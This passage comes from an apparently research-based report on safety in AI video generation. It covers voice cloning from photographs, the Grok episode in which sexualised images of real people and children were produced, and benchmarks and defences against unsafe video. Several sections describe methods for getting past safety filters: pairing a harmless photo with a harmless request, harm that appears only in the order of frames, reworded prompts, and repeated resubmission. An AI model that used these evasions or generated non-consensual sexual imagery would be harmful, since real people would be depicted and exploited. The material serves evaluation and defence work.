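Passing a login check is also much easier than sounding nearly identical. WeChat accepted at least one voice for all ten volunteers, but in a larger test with other speakers, Microsoft's service accepted at least one for only 0.5% of people and the Chinese company iFlytek's for 5.7%. Conventional clones made from real recordings also did poorly, at 5.5% on Microsoft's service and 2.0% on iFlytek's, though with only one attempt per person. The low rates may therefore be partly due to poor speech synthesis, and not just a lack of information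 in the face.

These studies suggest that a model can infer a person's general type of voice from a photograph, and sometimes a little more, but they give little reason to expect a near copy of that person's voice. If Pan's match was as close as TechNode reported, which nobody appears to have tested, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

### Separating memory from inference

A test could compare 40 people who have many hours of public video with 40 who have none. The groups should have the same sex ratio and similar ages, accents and speaking experience, because professional presenters may sound alike for reasons unrelated to their faces. Each person would provide a new, unpublished photograph taken against a plain wall. Seedance would generate five clips from each photograph, all using the same neutral sentence.

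Listeners who do not know the speakers would hear each clip without the picture and choose which of four real voices it most resembles. One voice would belong to the person in the photograph, and the other three to people of the same sex, accent and approximate age who sound as much like that person as possible. Barrington and colleagues chose similar voices by comparing numerical summaries of recordings, and the same method would work here. They also found that listeners were more likely to judge that two recordings came from the same person when the recordings were longer or the speech was scripted, so testers should use recordings of the same length and either script all of them or none.

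Guessing would give 25% correct answers, or 50 for the 200 clips in each group. The table shows some possible results, with one listener judging each clip.

| Correct, people with public video | Correct, people without | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (25%) | 50 (25%) | The voice does not match the individual, and Pan's listeners overrated it |
| 90 (45%) | 90 (45%) | The model infers individual traits from the face |
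| 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | The model mostly relies on memory |
| 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | The model uses both |

Suppose the scores are 120 and 60. If all the clips are independent, guessing has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1 correct answers. The score of 120 is then more than 11 standard deviations above chance, while 60 is only 1.6 above.

But the model might use almost the same voice in all five clips of a person. In the worst case, each group would provide only 40 independent results, and the standard deviation would rise to √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40), or about 6.8 percentage points. A score of 60% would still be about five standard deviations above chance, while 30% would be within one. These scores would be good evidence of memory but no clear evidence of inference.

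Because the four voices share a sex, accent and approximate age, a model that infers only those traits would also score 25%. A second round with voices from a random mix of adults would detect that ability. To measure how much the picture influences listeners, another panel could hear a real recording of each person and then watch the videos, some dubbed with a similar stranger's voice. If viewers accept the stranger's voice almost as often as the generated one, they are probably relying on the face.

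Testers could investigate the office in the same way, by asking viewers which of four real offices a generated room most resembles. If every photograph showed a plain wall, a rate of correct answers well above 25% would suggest that the model had learned about the room elsewhere.

Outsiders would struggle to run this experiment through ByteDance's own apps. The live check records each participant's voice, so a close match might come from that recording instead of the photograph. ByteDance could avoid this problem by testing the model internally.

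### Why permission for a photograph does not cover a voice

Someone who lets a friend animate their photograph has agreed to the use of a picture they can see. That permission does not extend to their voice or their office. They may not expect the system to add their voice, and they have had no chance to decide how others may use it. A voice carries its own risks because relatives recognise it on the phone and services such as WeChat accept it as proof of identity.

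The remedy depends on how the model obtained these details. If it memorised them, the developer could remove the person's videos from the training data and retrain the model. If it inferred the voice, there may be no recording to remove, and the risk extends to people who have never published their voices. A wrong guess can also do harm, such as when the model gives someone a foreign accent because of their appearance and viewers assume it is real.

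An operator could avoid both problems by using a stock voice for photographs of real people, unless the user supplied a voice they had permission to use. The result might fit the face less well. Operators would still need to test that the output keeps the chosen voice, because a model that generates sound and picture together might shift it towards the voice it associates with the face.

ByteDance's live check instead asks people to record their own face and voice, so they know the system will use both, and the platform can compare later uploads with the recording. The consent-based characters in OpenAI's Sora 2 follow a similar principle. But a live check mainly establishes who is in front of the camera. A consent system also has to record what the person agreed to, including whether others may use their voice, for what purposes and for how long, and it should let them change their mind.

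Such a check also has to withstand synthetic media. Jiang and colleagues' results show that a voice alone can be weak proof of identity. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) reports that voices generated from faces lack many of the artefacts that synthetic-speech detectors rely on, so these detectors may not help much. Asking for live video as well makes impersonation harder, though video generators are getting better at producing talking faces.

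A live check is also unsuitable when a film-maker has an actor's permission to use a portrait but the actor is not present. ByteDance accepts prior legal authorisation instead, so someone has to check whether the agreement covers the voice as well as the face.

Output filters protect celebrities better than they protect private individuals. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that ByteDance promised stronger safeguards for likenesses during its dispute with the studios. The company could easily find recordings of famous actors to compare with generated voices, but it has no recordings of most other people, so it cannot tell whether a generated voice is theirs. Collecting everyone's voice to close this gap would create a large biometric database with its own privacy risks.

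## Uploaded photographs as prompts: Grok and the SafeGen-Bench tests

Pan gave Seedance a photograph and no words. Most people who upload a photograph also type an instruction, and the two together can specify something that neither specifies alone. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for video generators, gives the example of a picture of two presidential candidates with a request to make them hug. The picture could come from a news site and the request would suit a family photograph, but the result is a realistic video of something that never happened.

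More accurate filters do not solve this problem if they judge the picture and the text separately. The request for a hug has to pass, because it is harmless with a photograph of two friends. The photograph of the candidates has to pass too, because a user may only want the camera to move slowly across it. If both pass, so does the combination. An operator can block the combination only by refusing many harmless requests or by judging the picture and the text together.

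The picture may supply the setting or a dangerous object, but its most important contribution is usually a person's likeness. A generator that accepts only text can depict celebrities, whose faces are common in training data, but it cannot reproduce the face of a user's classmate. An uploaded photograph removes that protection by supplying the face.

### What Grok allowed

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X added a feature for altering photographs with Grok. The Independent dates it to 29 December, while an AFP report carried by Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* puts it just before Christmas. The feature worked on any image on the platform, including photographs of people who had never used Grok. Many users turned photographs of real people, including children, into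 sexualised images, which Grok posted on X.

Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This was a more basic failure than the one in the candidates example, because the text alone was reason enough to refuse.

Grok also had a "spicy mode" for explicit content, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. The main estimates of scale count only images, although Grok could also make videos.

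### How many images

The most widely quoted figure, three million sexualised images in 11 days, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH counted 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

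Because the sample is so large, the first figure has a 95% margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children is proportionally less precise, ranging from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. Classification errors could matter more than either margin, because people disagree about what counts as sexualised and age is hard to judge from a picture.

The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure was higher partly because it also counted men and children and covered two more days. A third group, AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its material, according to Computer Weekly. The three studies used different definitions,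 but all suggest that sexualised images were a large part of what people used the feature for.

None of these figures is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or try to establish consent. Some images may show invented people, or users who edited pictures of themselves. The data therefore do not fully support the summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), which calls all three million images deepfakes.

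### The restrictions

X first responded publicly by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Suno similarly argued in Munich that users were responsible for its songs. The argument is stronger for X because Grok's users chose both the person and the edit, but it does not explain why Grok carried out the requests.

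On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok to paying users. Fewer people could then use the feature, and they were easier to trace, but Grok would still do the same things for them. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that this applied only in places where such images are illegal, so whether a photograph was protected could depend on where the user was.

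The restrictions also varied between products. Politico reported in January that X's changes did not cover Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The British media regulator Ofcom says that xAI restricted images of real people in revealing attire on the standalone Grok service after contact between the regulator and the company. Both accounts can be true if xAI added this restriction after Politico's report. Users in Britain have since lost all access to pornographic image generation in standalone Grok.

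Blocking new images does not remove old ones. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X on 15 January, when all of them were at least a week old. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated material was still available on Grok's platform.

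### Investigations without a verdict

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that one duty at issue is to update the risk assessment before making a significant change to a service. This duty is the most relevant to a developer because it applies before release. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

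By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case now focuses on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom also had no power to investigate how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots.

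The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published findings on X's compliance in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

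Malaysia blocked Grok, and some governments lifted their bans after xAI introduced safety measures. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation. Pending lawsuits accuse xAI of leaving out standard safeguards and of training Grok on abuse material, but no court has yet upheld these allegations.

#### A new ban in the European Union

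The clearest legal result so far is an EU ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate or sexually explicit material of real people without their consent. It covers realistic images, video and audio. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

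The ban covers apps built for this purpose and also forbids selling any system that lacks reasonable safety measures against such use, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported when lawmakers agreed on the text. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted in 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), thinks the ban could apply to an ordinary image generator if users can predictably make such material with it. A developer will therefore need evidence that its safeguards work. What counts as reasonable is still unsettled, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

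The ban may not cover everything Grok produced. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) summarises it as covering depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An image of an adult in revealing clothing could fall outside that definition, although X's January restriction covers it.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. The omission of Grok from X's reports supports her doubt, since the existing law required X to look for such risks. But the Digital Services Act covers Grok only as part of X and does not cover separate nudification apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* explains. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that 181 such sites drew more than 40 million visitors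 a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

Neither law sets a deadline for removing an image. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours. It also notes that takedown rules usually depend on victims finding the images themselves, which is a good reason to stop generators from producing them.

### Testing pictures and text together

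The Grok figures cover only what people did with one badly protected product. SafeGen-Bench tries to measure how well ordinary filters work when the picture and the text both look harmless. Earlier safety benchmarks for video mostly used text alone.

The benchmark has 392 pairs, each with a starting frame and a written instruction, in ten categories: violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm, illegal activities, animal cruelty, misinformation, copyright, privacy, and celebrities and politics. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe suitable pictures for each category, searched image and video collections for matches, and discarded unsuitable ones by hand. GPT-4 then wrote instructions that would turn each picture into a harmful video, and the researchers revised them. Some categories need two people in the frame, so the researchers cut figures out of separate photographs and put them against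 a shared background.

The SafeGen-Bench tests covered three open models and two commercial ones, all from around 2024. GPT-4o gave each video an unsafety score based on several frames. A second model scored quality, mainly how well the video followed the instruction.

| Model | Access | Unsafety (lower is safer) | Quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | Open | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | Open | 33.6 | 63.2 |
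| I2VGen-XL | Open | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | Commercial | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | Commercial | 17.1 | 46.9 |

The scores are averages of a judge's ratings, so a score of 44.5 does not mean that 44.5% of the requests produced a harmful video. Ma and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that such ratings agree with human ratings.

The researchers also ran the inputs through two existing filters, LLaMA-Guard for the text and LLaVA-Guard for the pictures. Used alone, these filters failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. They did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the text often reveals the purpose. However, the text filter caught only 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts.

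Some of these failures don't depend on the combination of picture and text, because the instructions describe violence openly and a good text filter should have stopped them. In seven of the paper's nine illustrated examples, the researchers consider the picture and the text each harmless on its own, but a separate result for all such pairs would have tested their claim more cleanly. The benchmark also contains no harmless pairs for comparison, so a filter that refused every request would get a perfect score.

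### When a weak model looks safe

Runway's model had the lowest unsafety score and the lowest quality score. Ma and colleagues suspect that it was safer partly because it often failed to do what the user asked. It struggled even with their harmless request for a dancing woman. A model that cannot animate a dance will probably also fail to animate a convincing fight, and a judge looking only for harm will rate the failed video as safe.

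The category scores fit this explanation. Runway's quality scores were lowest for violence, celebrities and misinformation, at 23 to 28 points. Its unsafety score averaged 9.2 in those three categories and 20.5 in the other seven.

Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though. I2VGen-XL was almost as bad at following instructions as Runway's model, but its unsafety score was nearly twice as high. Kling came close to Open-Sora-Plan in quality but was about nine points safer. Both commercial services have filters that rejected some requests, which probably accounts for part of their lead in safety. Rejections may also complicate the quality scores, because a refused request produces no video and the published averages do not separate refusals from failed attempts.

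An experiment with reworded prompts supports the same conclusion. The researchers reworded the self-harm prompts in two ways, which cut the text filter's detection rate from 35% to 9% and 13%. More requests would have reached the models, yet CogVideoX's unsafety score fell from 70.8 to 32.0 and 40.5, apparently because it followed the new wording less well. Open-Sora-Plan's score hardly changed. A better model would be more likely to follow the new wording, which would make the filter's failures much more serious.

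A simple formula shows why this is a problem for developers:

share of requests that cause harm = share that pass the filter × share of those that the model can carry out

If half of all harmful requests pass the filter and the model can carry out 30% of those, 15% of all harmful requests cause harm. If a new version can carry out 90%, the figure rises to 45% with the same filter. A safety result for an old model is therefore a poor guide to its successor's safety, and video models have improved greatly since the ones in this benchmark. The same effect may help explain why Hailuo-2.3 ranked so much higher for safety than for quality in the University of Hong Kong's comparison.

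Developers can distinguish working safeguards from a lack of ability by adding harmless requests of similar difficulty to the test. If a model can show one person handing another a cup but refuses to show a stabbing, its safeguards are probably working. If it can show neither, the test has measured the model's limited ability.

### What each safeguard costs

Operators can ban photographs of real people, ask for consent, set stricter limits for children or judge the picture and the text together. These measures differ most in how many legitimate requests they stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives a million requests, that 400,000 of them include a photograph of a real person, and that 10,000 of those are abusive. A ban on such photographs would stop all 400,000, including 390,000 legitimate requests.

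With a perfect face detector, a ban on pictures of real people would stop all 10,000 abusive requests, but also 390,000 legitimate ones, such as an animated portrait of a grandparent or a shop's video of its own staff. The check would often reject realistic pictures of invented people too. ByteDance accepted these drawbacks when it blocked realistic photographs after Seedance generated a voice for Pan, but the ban removes many users' main reason to upload a picture.

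A narrower ban, on sexualised edits of real people, would block far fewer legitimate uses. It would affect swimwear retailers, some artists and adults who want such images of themselves, but hardly anyone with an ordinary family photograph. A system could also enforce it without knowing who is in the picture or what they agreed to. The ban would not cover the hugging candidates, but if Grok had applied it reliably from the start, it would have prevented most of the harm described above.

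Consent is a better basis for deciding about other edits, but it is hard to establish. The people shown have to prove who they are, and the operator has to store sensitive records. Someone who wants to animate a wedding photograph might need permission from 30 guests, and any who have died cannot give it. Asking the uploader to tick a box avoids these problems but proves almost nothing. The EU now requires explicit and specific consent for intimate material, so a friend's general permission to "use my photo" would not be enough.

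An operator should refuse to make sexualised images of children in every case, regardless of consent. It is harder to decide what else to restrict when a picture shows a child. Software that estimates age makes mistakes, and a cautious operator will treat many young-looking adults as children. Those adults lose little if the stricter limit covers only sexual or revealing edits, but a limit on all animation would deny them the whole feature and stop parents from making birthday videos of their children. An operator can therefore set a much more cautious age threshold if the limit is narrow.

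#### Judging the picture and the text jointly

A joint filter gives both inputs to a model that can read images and text, and the model predicts what the finished video would show. The filter can then allow the hug for two friends and block it for two candidates. In the example above, a filter that catches 90% of abusive requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the others would block 9,000 abusive requests and 19,800 legitimate ones. The full ban would block about 20 times as many legitimate requests. Still, more than two thirds of the requests the filter blocked would be legitimate, and 1,000 abusive requests would get through.

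Ma and colleagues argue for judging both inputs together but tested only filters that look at one, so their results show that joint judgment is needed, but not how well it works. Joint judgment also has limits that better accuracy won't remove. A filter cannot determine whether the friends agreed to the video, or whether the user will label the candidates' hug as satire. It has to predict what the generator will add, which is difficult when the generator can produce a voice from a photograph alone. Running a second large model on every request also adds expense and delay.

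Checking the finished video removes the need to predict what it will show, but the operator then pays to generate videos that are blocked. The check works better if the filter can also compare the video with the original photograph to judge what the edit changed. A holiday picture may already show someone in swimwear, and a filter that checks only the video might refuse it even if the user asked only for moving waves.

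## Harmful video from text that passes the filter

A video can be harmful even if the user uploads nothing and types nothing suspicious. Suppose someone asks for a clip in which a woman takes a chocolate bar from a shop shelf, puts it in her pocket and leaves. Each part of the request is innocent, and any single frame could come from an ordinary shopping trip, but the clip shows a theft. In the opposite order, the same moments show her walking in, taking a chocolate bar out of her pocket and putting it back on the shelf.

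Image filters never had to deal with this, because a still picture has no order. Video services mostly inherited their filters from image generators, as Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*. A typical filter gives each sampled frame a score for how unsafe it looks and blocks the clip if any score exceeds a limit. The clip's score is therefore the highest frame score:

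clip score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)

Reordering the frames does not change the maximum score, so the theft and the return get the same score, and any limit allows both or blocks both. Averaging the scores has the same weakness.

A model that processes the whole clip may not solve the problem either. The researchers tested X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a text, on 168 real clips of people in motion. Shuffling the frames barely changed the average match score, which went from 0.2429 to 0.2430.

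### Harm that appears only over time

People notice the order of frames. Cao, Guo and colleagues showed 110 participants 61 generated clips that had passed a frame filter but that a model classified as harmful when given the frames in order. Each participant saw only one version of the clips.

| Version | Share of clips that participants would block |
|---|---|
| Video in the right order | 70.6% |
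| Eight stills in the right order | 59.8% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% |
| A single frame | 9.8% |

Participants would also block about 5% of harmless comparison videos. Fewer people objected to shuffled videos, and fewer still to reversed ones. Shuffling makes a video jerky and hard to follow, but this may not fully explain the drop, because reversed videos move smoothly. Most of the harm remains visible in stills, as long as the viewer sees several moments in sequence.

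The generator can also add harm that the user did not request. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, give the example of a request for a video of two men arguing. The request mentions no violence, but the model has to fill several seconds with plausible events and may turn the argument into a fight.

Text that passes the filter seems to produce harmful video fairly often in risky settings. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, wrote 130 plainly harmless requests on subjects close to danger. Their automated judge found harm in 23.8% of the videos, compared with 2.7% for ordinary requests. A better text filter cannot solve this, because it would have to block harmless requests.

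Harmless images and harmless speech can also combine into a harmful video. A clip of a smiling shopkeeper is harmless, and so is the sentence "this is the man who took the money" in a transcript that names nobody. When the sentence is spoken over the clip, the result is an accusation of theft against the shopkeeper. Checking the frames and the transcript separately would miss it.

Automated judges also struggle with such combinations. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests generators that produce sound and pictures together. Three AI models judged the outputs, but all three agreed on only 62.29% of them, and they missed some harm that depended on sound and picture together. Three experts therefore judged all 32,592 outputs and were unanimous on 96.26%.

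### T2VSafetyBench

Many current tests of text-to-video models build on *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 4,400 prompts meant to produce unsafe videos. The researchers took 2,325 from real users' requests, generated 1,230 with GPT-4 and made 845 with known methods of attacking image generators.

The prompts cover 12 categories: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content, public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, illegal activities, misinformation, copyright and trademarks, and temporal risk. Temporal risk covers videos whose frames look harmless separately but are unsafe as a sequence. Its three types are a series of actions, an object that changes into something else, and elements such as subtitles that take on a harmful meaning in sequence. Later papers often count these types separately, giving 14 categories.

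Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 one frame per second of each video, the original prompt and a definition of the category. GPT-4 rated how well the frames fitted the definition, and they classed a video as unsafe if it scored above 50%. Because GPT-4 received several frames at once, it could in principle detect a harmful sequence, but a three-second clip provided only about three frames. At least three volunteers also watched and judged each full video.

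| Model | All categories, GPT-4 | All categories, people | Temporal risk, GPT-4 | Temporal risk, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | 53.4% | 59.0% | 81.3% | 90.6% |
| Gen2 | 39.7% | 40.9% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Open-Sora | 53.9% | 52.1% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

The other three models scored low for temporal risk mainly because they were bad at continuous action. Miao and colleagues predicted that the risk would grow as models improved, and later results support this prediction. Zou and colleagues tested six newer products with 50 prompts for each of three types of temporal risk. Between 20% and 98% of the videos were harmful, depending on the product and the type of risk. Sora 2 had the highest rate for each type, from 92% to 98%.

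At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Lee, Park and colleagues reported attack success rates of 68.6% to 84.1% against five commercial products, including Sora 2.

### How the judge changes the rate

A success rate depends on who or what decides that a video is harmful. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 rated almost equal shares of Pika's and Open-Sora's videos unsafe, while people rated Pika's share seven percentage points higher. The disagreements were larger within individual categories. People considered 97.8% of Pika's videos in the disturbing-content category unsafe, but GPT-4 only 73.4%. For Stable Video Diffusion's videos in the political-sensitivity category, the error went the other way, with people rating 49.6% unsafe and GPT-4 70.2%.

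The rule that one unsafe frame makes the whole video unsafe can change the result even more. Cao, Guo and colleagues collected 107 videos that passed a filter checking eight of each video's 97 frames but were judged harmful by a model that saw frames in order. The same frame check caught 35 of the videos when applied to all 97 frames. The number of harmful videos in this set is therefore 0, 35 or 107, depending on the rule. The figure of 107 is probably somewhat too high, since people confirmed only 87% of the model's harmful verdicts on the clips they saw.

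The results also depend on the limit for counting a frame as unsafe. The researchers chose theirs so that the filter would block 5% of harmless clips, but had only 30 such clips to base it on. Resampling those clips repeatedly gave limits from 0.28 to 0.88. Across that range, the share of action prompts that produced a harmful video the filter missed varied from 27% to 62%.

Cao, Ding and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced their judge. In videos from unsafe prompts, their own judge flagged an average of 46.25 of 81 frames as harmful, while an independent model flagged 28.84. After they lowered the second model's threshold so that it flagged harmless material as often as the first, it flagged 61.29. The ranking of the defences stayed the same, so such tests may be more reliable for comparing defences than for measuring how much harm remains.

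Success rates also depend on whether researchers count videos or prompts. With the benchmark's action prompts, 12.5% of the videos that Cao, Guo and colleagues generated were harmful and passed the filter. But 32.7% of the prompts produced at least one such video in four attempts, which reflects the risk from a user who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second rate would be about 41% (1 − 0.875⁴). It is lower because the successes were concentrated in certain prompts.

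A third way of counting is misleading. If researchers try several wordings, keep the one that produced the worst video and report that same video as a success, the result partly reflects luck. In one early run of this kind, the apparent success rate was 46.7%, but it was 7.5% in a later test with fresh videos.

### Rewriting the request

Before the generator starts, TrajShield, a defence by Zou and colleagues, uses a language model to predict what the video will show. The model separates the fixed parts of the scene, such as people, place and style, from the action. It then describes the action's beginning, middle and end, and fills in events that the user left out.

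At each of these points it scores three risks: that the moment is harmful in itself, that it escalates from the previous one, and that the action will become harmful if it continues. If the highest score exceeds a limit, the model rewrites the action from the earliest risky point and leaves the rest unchanged. In the shop example, the woman might still take the chocolate bar but carry it to the till.

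TrajShield does not need access to the generator, so Zou and colleagues could test it with six commercial products. On 700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, it reduced attack success rates from 51–91% to 16–21% across the products. Human judges and the AI judge gave nearly the same results for the three products where the researchers compared them.

They also tried 50 real-world unsafe prompts. Success rates ranged from 20% to 48% without TrajShield. With it, they were under 6%, and two products produced no harmful videos. With a sample this small, the true success rate could be almost 6% even if all 50 attempts fail, at the 95% confidence level.

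On 300 harmless prompts, TrajShield only slightly reduced how well the videos matched the requests. The score for this fell from 0.717 to 0.701 on Google's Veo 3.1 and hardly changed on two other products. But these prompts described everyday activities, which contain little for TrajShield to alter. The greater concern is for a film-maker who wants a fight scene, because TrajShield is designed to turn a physical fight into a tense verbal standoff. The comparison with other defences covers safety and quality but not the time taken by the extra language-model calls.

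The defence's effectiveness depends heavily on which language model does the rewriting. On the video generator Kling, the rate for gore ranged from 16% to 42% across five language models. Another result suggests that analysing a risky request can make it worse. Without the final rewriting step, the rate for harmful sequences of actions on Kling was 64%, compared with 28% with no defence. Perhaps the remaining steps described events that the original prompt had left vague, making the harmful action easier for Kling to generate.

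### Intervening inside the model

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes how strongly the prompt's words influence the picture, without changing the prompt itself. In a video model, a mechanism called cross-attention determines which words matter for each part of the image. The researchers found that attack prompts produce unusual attention patterns, and that the difference grows as the model removes noise.

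SafeCA first records the normal range of attention for a set of harmless prompts, of which about 64 were enough. If a word later receives attention beyond that range, SafeCA multiplies its influence by

exp(−0.7 × excess)

where the excess is measured in standard deviations. A word two standard deviations over the limit keeps about 25% of its influence. Two further steps prevent attention from concentrating too heavily on a few words and pull the overall pattern back towards normal.

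With SafeCA, the success rate of the most successful of five existing attack methods fell from 61.07% to 20.46%. Liang and colleagues also report human judgments, but these add little confidence. Testing the five attacks with and without SafeCA gave ten results, and in nine of them the human rate is 88% of the automatic rate, to within 0.01 percentage points. Separate human judgments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

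The researchers compared SafeCA with other defences on 300 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. The similarity column shows how closely the frames from harmless prompts match those from the unprotected model, where 1 means identical.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Similarity for harmless prompts | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 1 | none |
| Keyword filter | 19.3% | 1 | 0.02 seconds |
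| SAFREE | 16.7% | 0.19 | 545.1 seconds |
| VideoEraser | 15.3% | 0.11 | 672.7 seconds |
| T2VShield | 15.0% | 0.38 | 17.1 seconds |
| SafeCA | 13.3% | 0.34 | 0.1 seconds |

SafeCA's lead over T2VShield, which rewrites prompts and checks the finished video, is about five of the 300 prompts and could be chance. SafeCA's speed is the clearer advantage. The low similarity means that harmless requests produce noticeably different videos, though not necessarily worse ones, since SafeCA's videos were slightly smoother than the unprotected model's. The simple keyword filter achieved more than half of SafeCA's reduction without changing the harmless videos.

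Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCA may miss harm that develops gradually over a long sequence. SafeCA searches for words with unusual influence, and the shop example may contain none.

Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, steer the model's internal state as a whole. They generate a set of videos, label them safe or unsafe with a classifier, and find the direction in the model's activations that best separates the two groups. During the first half of generation, REINS pushes the activations towards the safe side:

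new activation = old activation + λ × safe direction

The right strength λ depends on the model, and suitable values ranged from 3 to 410. Simple addition can distort colours, so the researchers then rescale the result.

REINS raised the average share of safe videos across nine open models from 51% to 74% on one set of prompts and from 25% to 46% on another. It takes almost no extra time, but it can make videos look worse. On the first set, an automated judge preferred the look of the steered video in 38.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The decline in visual quality was largest for models that start from an image.

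Operators can use SafeCA's attention controls or REINS only if they can change the model's internal calculations. For a closed product, SafeCA can at most identify suspicious words so that someone can rewrite the prompt.

### Checking the video while viewers watch it

Like Suno, some newer video generators play their output in short pieces while still creating it. Cao, Ding and colleagues measure the number of harmful frames that viewers see before the system stops the video. In a test with 599 videos, that number averaged 46.25 for unsafe prompts with no defence and 0.91 when a video-reading AI model checked every piece.

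Such a model takes too much computation to run on everything, so the researchers added a small detector that reads the generator's internal state and calls the larger model only when something looks suspicious. This left 2.35 harmful frames and cut the number of frames checked in harmless videos from 80.1 to 5.3. Doing about the same amount of checking on randomly chosen pieces left 37.20 harmful frames.

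The two-stage check took 0.56 seconds per video, compared with 1.85 seconds for checking every piece. Generating the video took 13.1 seconds. The check does not alter the videos it approves, so it does not affect their picture quality. When the researchers replaced the video-reading model with one that scores separate frames, viewers saw 8.26 harmful frames. The version with the video-reading model did better, but harmful sequences of actions were still its hardest category.

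### Attackers who know the defence

The tests of TrajShield, SafeCA and REINS used existing attack methods that were not designed to get past these defences. The defences' success rates are therefore closer to a best case. An attacker who knows that a system rewrites escalating scenes, for example, can look for requests that its language model does not classify as escalating.

Cao, Ding and colleagues tested a simpler attacker who submits the same prompt repeatedly and keeps whichever video gets through. Over the whole series of attempts, the number of harmful frames that got through rose from 2.53 to 8.28. Limiting repeated requests would help against this attack and doesn't require analyzing the video's content.

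Cao, Guo and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence, a detector that responds to the order of frames. Without the attack, the detector scored a harmful clip higher than a shuffled version about 74% of the time. The attack reduced this to 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

But the attack worked by making videos that stayed harmful even when shuffled, and such videos tend to contain frames that look harmful on their own, so an ordinary frame check could catch many of them. Together, the two checks held the attacker's success rate to about 30%. The detector used the same model that had decided which videos were harmful, which probably makes it look better than it is. The researchers also did not measure how many harmless videos the two checks would block.

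## What OpenAI tested before releasing Sora 2, and what users found afterwards

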